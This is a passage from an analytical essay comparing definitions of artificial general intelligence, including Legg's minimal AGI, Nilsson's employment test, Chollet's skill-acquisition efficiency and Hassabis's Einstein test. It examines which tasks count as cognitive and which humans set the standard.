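A real team would start with known weaknesses rather than search at random, and access to the machine's workings might suggest others. But people with similar backgrounds may all overlook the same thing. A team of software engineers might try hundreds of puzzles and never ask the machine to follow a knitting pattern. Some abilities also take longer to test than the search lasts. Legg considers it very important that a system can keep learning new skills over an extended period, but a team with two months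 cannot observe how a machine learns a job over a year.

Legg accepts the general point. He told Patel there might be something people can do that the machine can't, but if you can't find it "with some effort" you have an AGI for all practical purposes. He and Hutter had made a similar argument about random numbers in 2007. A sequence of digits may pass every test for randomness and still have a pattern that the tests missed. They concluded that we should keep the strict definition and try to improve the tests, rather than define randomness as whatever passes a particular set of tests.

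The same advice applies to minimal AGI. Suppose one team tests a machine in March and finds no gap, and a better team finds one in May. By Legg's definition, the machine was never AGI, and the March result was a mistake. If passing the test were the definition, the machine would have been AGI for two months and then stopped, without changing. So the test should count as evidence about whether a machine meets the definition. The strength of that evidence depends on who searched, for how long and with what access, none of which Legg specifies exactly.

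The searchers also need to agree on which failures count. If the machine can't solve a cryptic crossword, they have to decide whether that is something people can typically do. A survey could show how many people solve such crosswords, but not how many are enough for "typically". If the machine can't steer a bicycle through a crowd, they have to decide whether that task is cognitive, which no survey would settle. Legg's test has a procedure and a pass mark, as an operational definition should, but the team can't apply the pass mark until somebody has interpreted "typically" and "cognitive".

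### Did the standard move?

In 2023, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused Legg of lowering the standard for AGI. Legg had written on X that AGI was "not too far off" and had explained what he meant by the term. Marcus called this explanation "a subtle redefinition that dramatically moves the goal posts" and compared it to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven.

Legg's wording did vary, both in 2023 and afterwards:

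| Date | Occasion | What an AGI must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Post on X | Show "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do |
| 2023 | Interview with Patel | Do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do, possibly more" |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind podcast | "At least do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do" |

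Some of these differences are unimportant. "Sorts" and "kinds" mean the same, and "possibly more" and "at least" both make human ability a minimum. "Better than typical" and "virtually all" matter more. A machine that did each of 1,000 tasks exactly as well as a typical person would meet the wording of the interview and the podcast, but not of the post, because it wouldn't be better than typical at anything. A machine that was far better than people at 995 of those tasks but couldn't do the other five would arguably meet the wording of the post, since 995 out of 1,000 is virtually all, but it would fail the two-stage test.

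So the post is stricter about how well a machine must do and more lenient about how many tasks it may fail. Real AI systems look much more like the second machine than the first, so the post's wording is harder for them to satisfy. Legg probably didn't mean to make the standard stricter between 2023 and 2025, though. He had already told Patel that he would want to be sure a system "didn't have a gap", so "virtually all" was probably a looser way of putting the same idea in a short post.

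Marcus was complaining about an earlier change. In 2022 he published his own definition of AGI, which required "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", and asked Legg for his. Marcus recalls that there was no controversy between them. Around the same time, he offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive, based on five criteria. Ordinary untrained people could meet only three of them, and Marcus says the field generally found the list reasonable. He concludes that before the excitement over large language models, everyone assumed AGI meant more than beating ordinary people.

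This is good evidence that Marcus had a more demanding standard in 2022 and that others found it acceptable, but weaker evidence that Legg shared it. People often don't object to a colleague's definition when nothing depends on the difference, and this difference only became important once Legg said that AGI was near. Marcus also understates Legg's standard. He paraphrases it as beating the average untrained person "on many tasks", and later as beating most untrained people "most of the time". Legg had written "virtually all" tasks, which is a much harder condition.

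Marcus's argument about reliability is better. People are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person, because we expect calculators to be right every time. Marcus thinks an AGI should be just as reliable, and should decline the tasks it can't do. Legg's wording requires neither, so a machine could make mistakes in arithmetic as long as it made fewer than a typical person.

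However, this argument is about what we should want from a machine, while Legg was trying to say when a machine belongs in the same category as people. A person who makes mistakes in long multiplication is still generally intelligent. Legg could therefore be right about where the category begins even if Marcus is right that engineers should aim higher. In his post, Legg had complained that some people now wanted a standard that most humans would fail, so each of them thought the other side was changing the standard.

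Legg and Marcus disagreed less about the machines. Marcus listed things he doubted AI could do in 2023, such as coping with unusual situations on the road, answering questions about a new film and learning the rules of chess from brief instructions. Typical people can do all of these. If Marcus was right, a searcher in Legg's test could have used any item on the list to disqualify the machines, although the driving example would count only if the team accepted driving as cognitive. Legg also thought that AGI hadn't arrived, but he believed it was close.

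In 2026 the wording changed again, and the standard seems to have risen. In March, Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, wrote that a system with "all the cognitive capabilities that humans have" would mark a historic moment. In September, Legg became one of three directors of the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays about AGI. According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026), the platform's launch essay requires an AGI to have every cognitive capability of the human brain. This wording omits "typically", yet Legg still used the lower standard for his forecasts. In an interview that month, he repeated his prediction about "minimal AGI", according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

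How much higher the new standard is depends on what "the human brain" means. If it means an ordinary person's brain, the definition is close to minimal AGI. If it covers everything any human brain has been able to do, including Einstein's and Mozart's, the definition matches what Legg called full AGI nine months earlier.

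## Which tasks count as cognitive things?

Legg limits AGI to "cognitive things", and many other definitions use a similar phrase, but researchers have never agreed on what "cognitive" excludes. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, wrote in 2026 that similar-looking definitions can differ on whether an AGI must do all tasks or only cognitive ones. She quotes Ajeya Cotra's warning that people can easily interpret phrases like "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in "massively different ways".

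### Cognitive as opposed to what?

People often use "cognitive" to mean "not physical". They also use it to mean "not emotional", which includes reasoning and memory but perhaps not kindness. A psychologist might use it for any mental process, including the perception and planning behind a physical act. Each of these meanings has borderline cases.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has described AGI as able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object that this seems to leave out physical tasks such as locomotion. If "cognitive" means "not physical", it also leaves out making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which requires hands. But much of the difficulty of that task is mental, since the visitor has to guess where the owner keeps the coffee and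 work out how to use a new machine, so most of it is cognitive under the psychologist's reading. Definitions based on paid work include the task under either reading, because housekeepers and baristas earn money for it.

Driving needs even less strength. A driver mostly has to see, predict and decide, so driving is hard to exclude under the psychologist's reading. Definitions based on paid work include it because taxi and lorry drivers are paid to do it. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) and the computer scientist Ernest Davis say, among other things, that AI could not yet drive as well as an average adult.

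Comforting a friend can be done over the phone, so it counts as cognitive if "cognitive" means "not physical", but perhaps not if the word means "not emotional". A definition based on paid work excludes it because nobody pays for it, but includes the very similar work of a marriage counsellor.

Negotiating pay involves words, numbers and guesses about what the other side will accept, and most people would probably call it cognitive however they define the word. Definitions based on paid work include it when an agent or a union official negotiates for others, but it is unclear whether they include an employee asking for a rise.

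Learning a trade over several months differs from the other four cases because it is a way of becoming able to do tasks. An apprentice electrician can do few of the trade's tasks in the first week. Testing what a system can do today doesn't measure this kind of learning, which is the most important of the five cases if we define intelligence as the ability to learn.

Some researchers pick tasks that don't require a body. The roboticist Rodney Brooks imagines an agent that plans a dialysis ward, including its layout, machines, staff and workflow, and tries to make it a place that patients will rate highly. The agent never has to touch anything, but it needs to know a good deal about how people move, get tired and feel when they are ill. So a task that doesn't require a body isn't necessarily purely intellectual.

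### Coffee and a degree

One way to avoid defining "cognitive" is to choose a single task that only a general system could plausibly do. In 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that any robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. J. Storrs Hall turned this into a test at a 2009 workshop, which he describes in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2012 paper by workshop participants Adams, Arel and colleagues, also includes the test.

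The robot starts at the front door of a typical home. It must knock, explain itself to a householder who has no special knowledge of robots, find the kitchen and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

Hall thinks this tests generality for an economic reason. Engineers could program most of the necessary skills by hand, but building a coffee maker into the robot would be much cheaper. So the only economical way to pass is to build a robot that can learn, and such a robot could learn similar chores too. Hall guesses that a ten-year-old could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice in different kitchens.

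This argument depends on nobody finding a shortcut. MIRI's 2013 article *What is AGI?* gives two reasons to be careful. In 1958, leading AI researchers thought a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual work, but Deep Blue could only play chess. A researcher in the 1960s might similarly have taken a self-driving car as proof of AGI, but Google's engineers built one partly by mapping almost every road in the country in advance. A company that hoped to sell millions of household robots might similarly find it worthwhile to collect data on kitchens.

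Goertzel proposed a different test, in which a robot enrols at a human university, takes classes in the same way as the other students and gets a degree. Adams and colleagues, who include Goertzel, describe a school version without a robot, which tests social skills but not seeing or moving. The agent appears as a figure on a large classroom screen and receives the textbooks and events in symbolic form. If necessary, hidden staff interpret speech and gestures for it. The researchers would assess its academic progress and survey its classmates about its social behaviour.

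A language model with no body might pass the school version but could not attempt the coffee test. A ten-year-old could make good coffee but fail a university chemistry course, although nobody doubts that children have general intelligence. MIRI lists the coffee test as apparently the easier of the two, but it may be the harder one for machines, because skills that people find easy, such as moving around, are often harder for computers than skills people find difficult, such as chess. Goldfeder and colleagues call this Moravec's paradox.

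Student tests can also give misleading results about AI because people designed them to distinguish between human beings, as Davis warns in a chapter published by the OECD. A law exam does not check whether candidates can find the exam hall or recognize a joke, since nearly all of them can. A machine might have the rare abilities that the exam measures but lack the common ones that the examiners took for granted.

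### Work that people are paid for

Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI, proposed a much broader test in 2005. The Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his description of this "employment test", which requires AI programs to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson meant the test to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation.

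Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs includes financial examiner, computer programmer and proofreader, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected some colleagues to complain that this was far too difficult, and answered that "humans do all of those things". A task counts in his test if it is part of somebody's job, so the test doesn't depend on the word "cognitive".

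Nilsson later specified that machines need only be capable of doing the jobs, whether or not anyone automates them. He pointed out that many of today's jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI favoured his test and suggested giving machines a vocational exam for each job on a standard list. It acknowledged that this was a bit unfair, since probably no single person could pass all the exams.

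OpenAI's charter, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, also defines AGI by paid work, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a higher standard than Nilsson's test, which requires only acceptable work. But the range is narrower, because Nilsson wanted to cover the jobs people do and OpenAI's definition calls only for most of the valuable work. The wording does not exclude physical work.

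OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives another definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work. Robots might drive, clean, pack and build better than people do but be unable to follow an abstract argument. If those jobs made up most of the economy's value, the robots would meet the charter's definition, but few people would call them generally smarter than humans.

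Adams and colleagues warn that a developer could handle any long list of tasks by writing a separate narrow program for each one and adding a simple switch that picks the right program. They call this the "big switch statement". A company with a thousand such programs might pass Nilsson's employment test without having any system that could learn another job. Nilsson wanted "general-purpose, educable systems", but his test measures only the share of jobs that machines can do.

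### Learning something new

François Chollet thinks a list of skills is the wrong test of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can reach any level of skill at a fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data. When a person plays chess well, we can infer something about their general ability, because they must have learned chess with abilities that are useful for much else. We can't infer the same about a chess program, since most of the intelligence involved may have been its programmers'. Chollet concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range of tasks.

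He therefore defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks. This takes account of three things:

- Priors are what the system already knew or had built in before it met the task.
- Experience is how much practice or data it needed.
- Generalization difficulty is how far the situations it must handle differ from those it has practised on.

Roughly, a system scores higher if it handles harder generalization and needs fewer priors and less experience. Suppose two programs play a new card game equally well. One started with detailed knowledge of similar games and played a million practice hands, while the other started with very little and played fifty. They would score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet would rate the second program as far more intelligent.

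This program might still fail the employment test. If it could learn any job in a week but had not yet learned one, it would score zero on its first day. The company with a thousand narrow programs would do very well on Nilsson's test but very badly on Chollet's. A robot that makes coffee in any kitchen passes Hall's test, but its result on Chollet's would depend on how many kitchens it had practised in.

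Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when we only want a task done. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, raises a more basic doubt. One speaker agrees that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that our "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence is nothing more than that. A doctor who can no longer form new memories might still diagnose familiar illnesses well. She learns almost nothing, yet most people would still call her intelligent. Chollet could answer that her skills are the product of intelligence she had earlier, but that doesn't quite match how we use the word "intelligent".

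Chollet's definition still needs a list of tasks, because somebody has to choose its scope. He chose a human-like scope and designed his benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, around knowledge that people seem to have from birth. A system that quickly learns new puzzles of that type may be slow to learn how to wire a house.

These differences affect judgements of actual AI systems. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under definitions based on task performance but not under those based on learning efficiency. It couldn't be judged under definitions based on paid work without evidence that AI could replace workers. The systems are out of date and Aguilera Briones did all the scoring,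 but the definitions measure different things, so their disagreement doesn't depend on small differences in the scores.

### How many tasks is "most"?

Even people who agree on what belongs on the list can disagree about how to count it. Take ten of Nilsson's jobs, and imagine a system that can do the four desk jobs (programmer, proofreader, paralegal and financial examiner) but none of the six manual ones. The result depends on how finely the list divides the work:

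| How the list divides the work | Entries on the list | Entries the system can do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry for each job | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Five entries for different kinds of programmer | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| A single entry for all manual work | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| A single entry for all desk work | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The system can do most of the jobs on two of these lists and fewer than half on the other two. None of the lists is obviously wrong. A software company would probably distinguish several kinds of programmer, and a builder would never treat a roofer's helper and a hand packer as the same job.

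OpenAI's reference to economic value suggests weighting each job by the wages it earns. Dividing a job in two then makes no difference, because its wages are divided too. Suppose that equal numbers of people do each of the ten jobs, and that desk jobs pay $100,000 a year and manual jobs $40,000. The system can then do 62.5% of the work by value. But this method gives no weight to looking after one's own children, which is unpaid. It also needs wages from a fixed date. Otherwise, if machines make proofreading almost free, the system loses credit for a job it does perfectly.

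How many tasks a definition requires matters just as much. Toner's list of definitions includes one from Google DeepMind that requires AI to match humans at "most cognitive tasks" and one from Hassabis that requires "all the cognitive capabilities" humans can exhibit. In a 2023 post, Legg asked for "virtually all" tasks. On a list of 1,000 equally important tasks, a system could fail 499 and still do most of them. "All" would allow no failures, and "virtually all" might allow five, twenty or fifty, so two people could use the phrase without noticing that they meant different numbers.

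A definition with "all" avoids the problem of counting. A system that fails at part of a job fails the definition whether the list has one entry for that job or ten. But any borderline case can then decide the verdict. A machine that could do everything except comfort a grieving friend would be AGI only if comforting is not a cognitive task. With "most", a single borderline case hardly ever matters, but how the list divides tasks can change the verdict. "Virtually all" has both problems. A system that fails one task in 100 scores 99%, but if that task is split into 50 parts and the system fails them all, its score falls to 66%.

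### Is a system general if you can ask it anything?

Another approach does without a list. In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the most important parts of AGI had arrived with the language models of the time. They describe five ways the models were general: the models covered a huge range of topics, performed many kinds of task, handled images and sometimes sound as well as text, worked in dozens of languages, and could take instructions for new tasks.

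They put particular weight on the last of these. A narrow system can do only the tasks its engineers had in mind, even if they trained it on many, but a user can give a language model a task that nobody planned for, such as finding "equiantonyms", a made-up word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. The possible tasks then include "anything that can be described".

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented citations and made simple arithmetic mistakes. They compared the models with ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but is now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. In their view, a flawless system would be a superintelligence.

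Agüera y Arcas extended the argument in 2026, when he told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Musser notes that this isn't true of people, since some patients with brain damage lose language but can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in language models.

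Marcus and Davis objected in 2023 that breadth is not enough without competence. They particularly criticized the claim that the models could perform "competently at pretty much any information task" that humans can do, that can be expressed in ordinary language and that has measurable results. They listed language-only tasks that, in their view, the models could not do competently, such as cross-examining a hostile witness or reading and understanding a whole book. A nine-year-old was better than the models at multiplying five-digit numbers. They added that nobody calls the World Wide Web or graphics chips AGI, although both also turned out to be useful far beyond their original purpose.

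The comparison with the web is not very strong, because people use the web to do new things, whereas a language model attempts the new task itself. The failures on their list also come from the models of 2023. But their main point doesn't depend on those models, because a system that accepts any request may still answer many of them badly. Two of the meanings of "general" that Wang listed differ in this way, since being able to try any problem is not the same as being able to solve the problems that humans can solve. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim that the models can do more than try, but their argument from open-endedness establishes only that the models can try. They need separate evidence that the results are good.

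Their claim also excludes making coffee, which isn't an "information task," and probably comforting a friend, which doesn't seem to have "quantifiable performance." It doesn't cover learning a trade over months either, because the learning they describe takes place within a prompt.

### Are people general?

All these approaches except Chollet's start with things people do, and even Chollet's has a human-like scope. Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argued in February 2026 that this is a mistake because people are specialists. Evolution made us good at what we needed to survive, and they argue that we feel general only because we can't perceive our own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever. A modern computer can easily beat him, so they say he is good at chess only by human standards. Some animals can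 also do things people can't do well, such as finding their way by echoes.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that a definition based on human tasks isn't about generality. It also leaves out useful tasks that no human can do. They propose to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at any task humans can do and can learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns.

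In December 2025, two months before the paper, Hassabis and Elon Musk objected that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

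They are right that people can solve only a tiny part of all possible problems, but "general" doesn't have to mean "able to do everything". A general practitioner can't perform brain surgery but still treats a much wider range of illnesses than a brain surgeon. In the same way, people are far more general than Deep Blue. The Carlsen example is also about level of skill rather than range of tasks. A computer beats him at chess, but he can presumably also make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. The example of echoes is better, because it concerns a kind of task that people can hardly do at all.

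Another argument for using human abilities is that humans are the only example of general intelligence we know. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute this argument to two groups of researchers, led by Dan Hendrycks and Meredith Morris. It is a good reason to start with human abilities, and it resembles Legg's reason for choosing them. But we can't tell from a single example which of its features are essential. Someone who had seen only one vehicle, a bicycle, would not know whether a vehicle needs pedals. Similarly, we can't tell from humans alone whether a general intelligence has to be able to walk, see or comfort a friend.

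Goldfeder and colleagues also restrict which tasks count. They include tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", because otherwise the list would include infinitely many useless tasks. They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible ways to define utility, but leave the choice to others.

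## Which people set the standard?

Definitions of AGI often refer to what people can do without specifying which people, or how many. It is true that people can swim, although many adults can't, that people can operate on a human heart, although hardly anyone can, and that people can fly to the moon, although nobody could do it alone. In a World Economic Forum podcast, for example, Benjamin Larsen describes AGI as a system that can learn and apply knowledge across a range of tasks comparable to a human being's. That standard would be very different depending on whether the human being was a ten-year-old, a heart surgeon or an astronaut.

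### Five readings of "people can"

The phrase has at least five readings, and most of them have a definition or test to match.

- Nearly everyone can do it. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, probably comes closest to this reading. It asks simple everyday questions, and its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, which uses very difficult ones. None of the 18 models tested was right on every repeated attempt, according to Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026), though the best solved nearly every type of question at least once.
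- The median adult can do it, meaning the person in the middle if we line everyone up by score. This is a natural reading of Legg's minimal AGI. The online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* similarly uses "strong AGI" for a system that can do everything the average person can do on a computer.
- A trained person can do it. A reader of that essay proposed that an AGI should do every computer task as well as the median human after a month's training.
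- At least one person can do it. Legg's full AGI belongs here, and so does the standard that Demis Hassabis prefers.
- Humanity can do it together. Definitions of AGI rarely ask for this, but some famous individual achievements partly belong here. Einstein needed his friend Marcel Grossmann's help with the mathematics of general relativity, and astronomers had spent decades measuring the oddity in Mercury's orbit that the theory explained.

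Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would become "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). A machine could meet this standard on a task without matching the experts, although it sounds like a demand for expert ability. Fewer than one person in a thousand is a surgeon, so a machine could be better at surgery than 99.9% of humanity and worse than every surgeon. The same is true of tuning pianos or translating Finnish, which almost no one has learned to do.

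The reader who suggested a month's training was trying to solve a similar problem. Most people in the world don't know the rules of chess, so the median person can't play at all, but we would expect an AGI to play a decent casual game. A month is enough to learn chess, but not surgery or Finnish. The essay's author suggested "appropriate training" instead. The machine would get the same training if needed, since it couldn't know an organisation's secret procedures in advance. For surgery, appropriate training takes many years, and nobody knows whether the median person would complete it.

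In conversation, people often use themselves as the standard. Legg says in the Google DeepMind podcast that some people outside technology ask him whether AI already has human intelligence, since it speaks more languages than they do and is better at maths and physics.

### Nobody is typical at everything

The median seems a modest standard, but it becomes very demanding when a system has to reach it on every task.

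Suppose we give a large population ten tests of unrelated abilities. Half the people reach the median on the first test, half of those also reach it on the second, and so on. Only 1 person in 1,024 reaches it on all ten. With 33 tests, we would expect about one such person on Earth.

In practice, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5 and the scores are jointly normal, a standard model in which each test's scores follow a bell curve, the share of people who reach the median on all ten rises to 1 in 11.

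We can see why by splitting each score into two parts that vary equally. One is a general part, which a person brings to every test, and the other is a special part for that test alone. Both average zero, and a person reaches the median on a test when the two parts add up to at least zero. Someone with a general part of −1 therefore needs a special part of at least +1 on every test. To reach the median on all ten tests, a person's general part, with its sign reversed, must be lower than all ten special parts. These eleven numbers are independent and come from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the lowest, and the chance of reaching all ten medians is 1 in 11. The same argument gives 1 in 1,001 for 1,000 tests.

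A system that performs at the median on every task is therefore unlike a typical person. Legg's first stage might include thousands of tasks. Half of us could equal or beat such a system on any one of them, but hardly anyone could match it on all of them.

We could set a lower mark, such as what 95% of people can do. The table shows the share of people who would pass every task:

| Number of tasks | Median, unrelated tasks | Median, correlation of 0.5 | 95% mark, unrelated tasks | 95% mark, correlation of 0.5 |
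|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 60% | 75% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 1% | 0.6% | 44% |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 0.1% | almost 0 | 19% |

The lower mark lets many more people pass, especially when the tasks are related. But on a list of 100 unrelated tasks, each of which 95% of people can do, over 99% of people would still fail at least one. With 1,000 tasks, about four people in five would fail at least one even if performance on different tasks had a correlation of 0.5.

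Most people who are excluded fail because the standard requires success at every task. If scores were averaged across tasks instead, half the people in this model would reach the median overall, however long the list was. The standard could also allow a machine as many failures as a person has. If 95% of people can do each of 100 tasks, the average person fails five. A machine that failed five would be typical in that sense, but Legg's test would disqualify it after one failure.

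### The case for a low bar

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* objects to definitions that require AGI to do anything any human can do. People vary so much that this standard requires the abilities of a genius, although it sounds like ordinary human ability. The author complains of "an accidental sleight-of-hand" in which people present AGI as a human-level milestone and then call it distant because AI can't do things that almost no human can do either. Like Legg, the author thinks a definition of general intelligence shouldn't exclude most people.

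The author also has a practical reason. If the first milestone with a name is very far off, the public may not notice how fast AI is improving. The essay therefore proposes names for earlier stages:

- "Baby AGI" can solve unfamiliar problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average. The author thinks it clearly exists.
- "Weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but may lack abilities such as long-term memory or perception.
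- "Strong AGI" can do everything an average person can do on a computer.
- "Weak ASI" matches the best humans. Most of the definitions the author dislikes would fall here.

Strong AGI has the problem shown in the table. If a system must reach the average on every computer task, most people would fail that definition too. The two lower stages largely avoid this problem because they depend mainly on reasoning rather than a long list of tasks.

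One reader reversed the title's claim, arguing that a definition of AGI is bad if it includes most humans. The reader's first reason was that everything interesting humanity does depends on abilities most humans lack. The second was that people have read for years that AGI might kill everyone, so they will assume the term means something that powerful. The author replied that such warnings were mostly about superintelligence, and that it is better to clarify a muddled term than to leave it muddled.

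The first reason shows that exceptional abilities matter, but not that they are necessary for generality. Most people will never make a scientific discovery, but we don't think their intelligence is narrow. The second reason is stronger because a word's associations affect how people understand it, regardless of its definition.

Another reader said the disagreement had become so sharp because AI had improved unevenly. People had expected a system as capable as GPT to also do the other things humans do on a computer. Instead, GPT analysed differential equations better than most mathematics graduates but couldn't reliably cite a reference. If AI had improved evenly, it might have passed the low and high bars in quick succession, and the choice between them would have mattered less.

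A definition of AGI based on learning must also specify whose learning ability the machine has to match. Several readers preferred researcher Steven Byrnes's view that AGI is about being able to work out how to do things it doesn't yet know how to do. The essay's author agreed, but objected that Byrnes required this ability at the level of a human genius.

### The full range of human cognition

In a podcast interview, Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". His reason is that the brain is the only known example of general intelligence.

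That reason doesn't by itself justify such a high standard, because no single brain has had all these abilities. But Hassabis may be thinking of the brain as a design. Most human brains share much the same design, which has produced both physicists and composers, so a machine that matched it should be able to become either. This reading is attractive, but it sets the standard at what a person could have become with a different education and life, which nobody can measure.

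Hassabis gave more specific requirements in a September 2025 summit interview, transcribed by The Singju Post as *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science* (2025). He said AI could perhaps prove a conjecture someone gave it but couldn't yet come up with a new one. He wanted a system that could make the intuitive leaps of the best scientists, because he thinks AGI should be the ultimate tool for science.

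He also wanted consistency. He called it "a nonsense" to describe the systems of the time as having PhD-level intelligence, because they reached that level only in some areas. A general intelligence, he said, should perform at PhD level "across the board" and shouldn't be able to make simple mistakes in counting or school mathematics. No human meets this standard. Someone with a PhD in physics usually can't do research in medieval history, and even good physicists sometimes miscount.

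### The Einstein test

Hassabis suggests testing an AI system's creativity by giving it only the knowledge that existed before one of Einstein's discoveries and seeing whether it can make the discovery. Accounts of this "Einstein test" differ on the cutoff year and the theory to be discovered.

In September 2025, the cut-off was 1901 and the target was special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), at a summit in India in February 2026 the cut-off was 1911 and the target was general relativity, which he completed in 1915. Kanchwala gives the same dates in October 2026. But also in October, 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, dated the 1901 version to February and gave the target as all of Einstein's famous 1905 papers, including those on the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion. In another interview, *Google DeepMind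 CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis gives no year and asks only whether a system could find relativity with the information Einstein had.

Hassabis has therefore described at least two versions, and 程 probably attached the earlier one to the later occasion. The versions aren't equally difficult. By 1905, Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had already worked out much of the mathematics of special relativity, so others were close to it. General relativity was a bigger step, but a machine with the knowledge of 1911 would already have special relativity and Einstein's first papers on gravity.

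*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) explains why general relativity might be especially hard for a language model to discover. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds a general rule in many observations, deduction works out what follows from a rule, and abduction invents a new hypothesis to explain what we see. Einstein had too little experimental data to find general relativity by induction, and he couldn't deduce its basic assumptions because the deductions had to start from them. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly have done the deductions if someone had supplied those assumptions, but argues that it could not have made the "jump" to them. A model that passed the test would disprove that argument.

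Passing the Einstein test would not clearly show that a system is AGI. The Asia Business Daily reports Hassabis as saying that a system that passed would be AGI. In The Singju Post's transcript, he calls creativity "one of the tests" and says that a system that found special relativity would perhaps be nearing AGI. This more careful version fits his definition better, because a machine might derive general relativity and still be unable to count the chairs in a photograph. It would then pass the test without having the full range of human cognition.

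Failing the test wouldn't show much about generality either. Nearly every physicist in 1911 had access to the same published knowledge as Einstein and didn't find the theory, but they were generally intelligent. A language model might also fail simply because it was poorly trained, since removing everything written after 1911 would leave it far less text to learn from. The test is much better as a measure of exceptional scientific creativity than as a boundary for general intelligence.

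Hassabis's second test of creativity is whether a machine can invent a game as elegant and beautiful as Go. People with good taste in games would have to judge the result. It is also unclear which people the machine is being compared with, since nobody knows who invented Go or whether a single person did.

### Who counts as typical?

If the bar is typical human performance, a machine doesn't have to match a genius, but someone still has to choose whose performance counts as typical. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human" is not a well-defined standard because people differ individually and in culture, development, schooling and access to tools. Each of these differences can change whether a machine counts as AGI.

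The standard depends on the ages of the people sampled. Speed at simple mental tasks peaks at around twenty, whereas vocabulary usually keeps growing into middle age or later. A sample of students therefore sets a high standard for speed and a low one for vocabulary, and a sample of pensioners does the opposite. Including small children in the sample lowers both standards.

Schooling affects how people reason as well as what they know. In the early 1930s, the psychologist Alexander Luria told villagers in Uzbekistan that all bears in the far north are white and that a certain place is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many of those without schooling refused to answer because they had never been there. They could reason well about things they knew, but they weren't used to drawing conclusions from a stranger's premises. The typical secondary-school graduate finds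 such a puzzle easy, but the typical person in Luria's villages may not have been able to solve it. Burnell and colleagues' proposed sample would include only adults with at least a secondary education or its equivalent.

The share of disabled people in a sample can determine whether a task is on the list. Among people of northern European descent, about 8% of men and 0.5% of women have trouble telling red from green. In a sample with equal numbers of each, nearly 96% can tell the colors apart, so the task counts as something 95% of people can do. In a sample of only men, 92% can, so the task is not on the list. A machine that confused red with green would fail by the first sample and pass by the second. Leaving disabled people out of the sample would raise the standard further, and would also imply that their abilities are irrelevant to general intelligence.

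Culture matters even for something as basic as language. Typical people can speak a language, but fewer than one person in four speaks English, the most widely spoken one, so no particular language is typical of people worldwide. Developers who require good English have therefore already chosen a narrower group as the standard.

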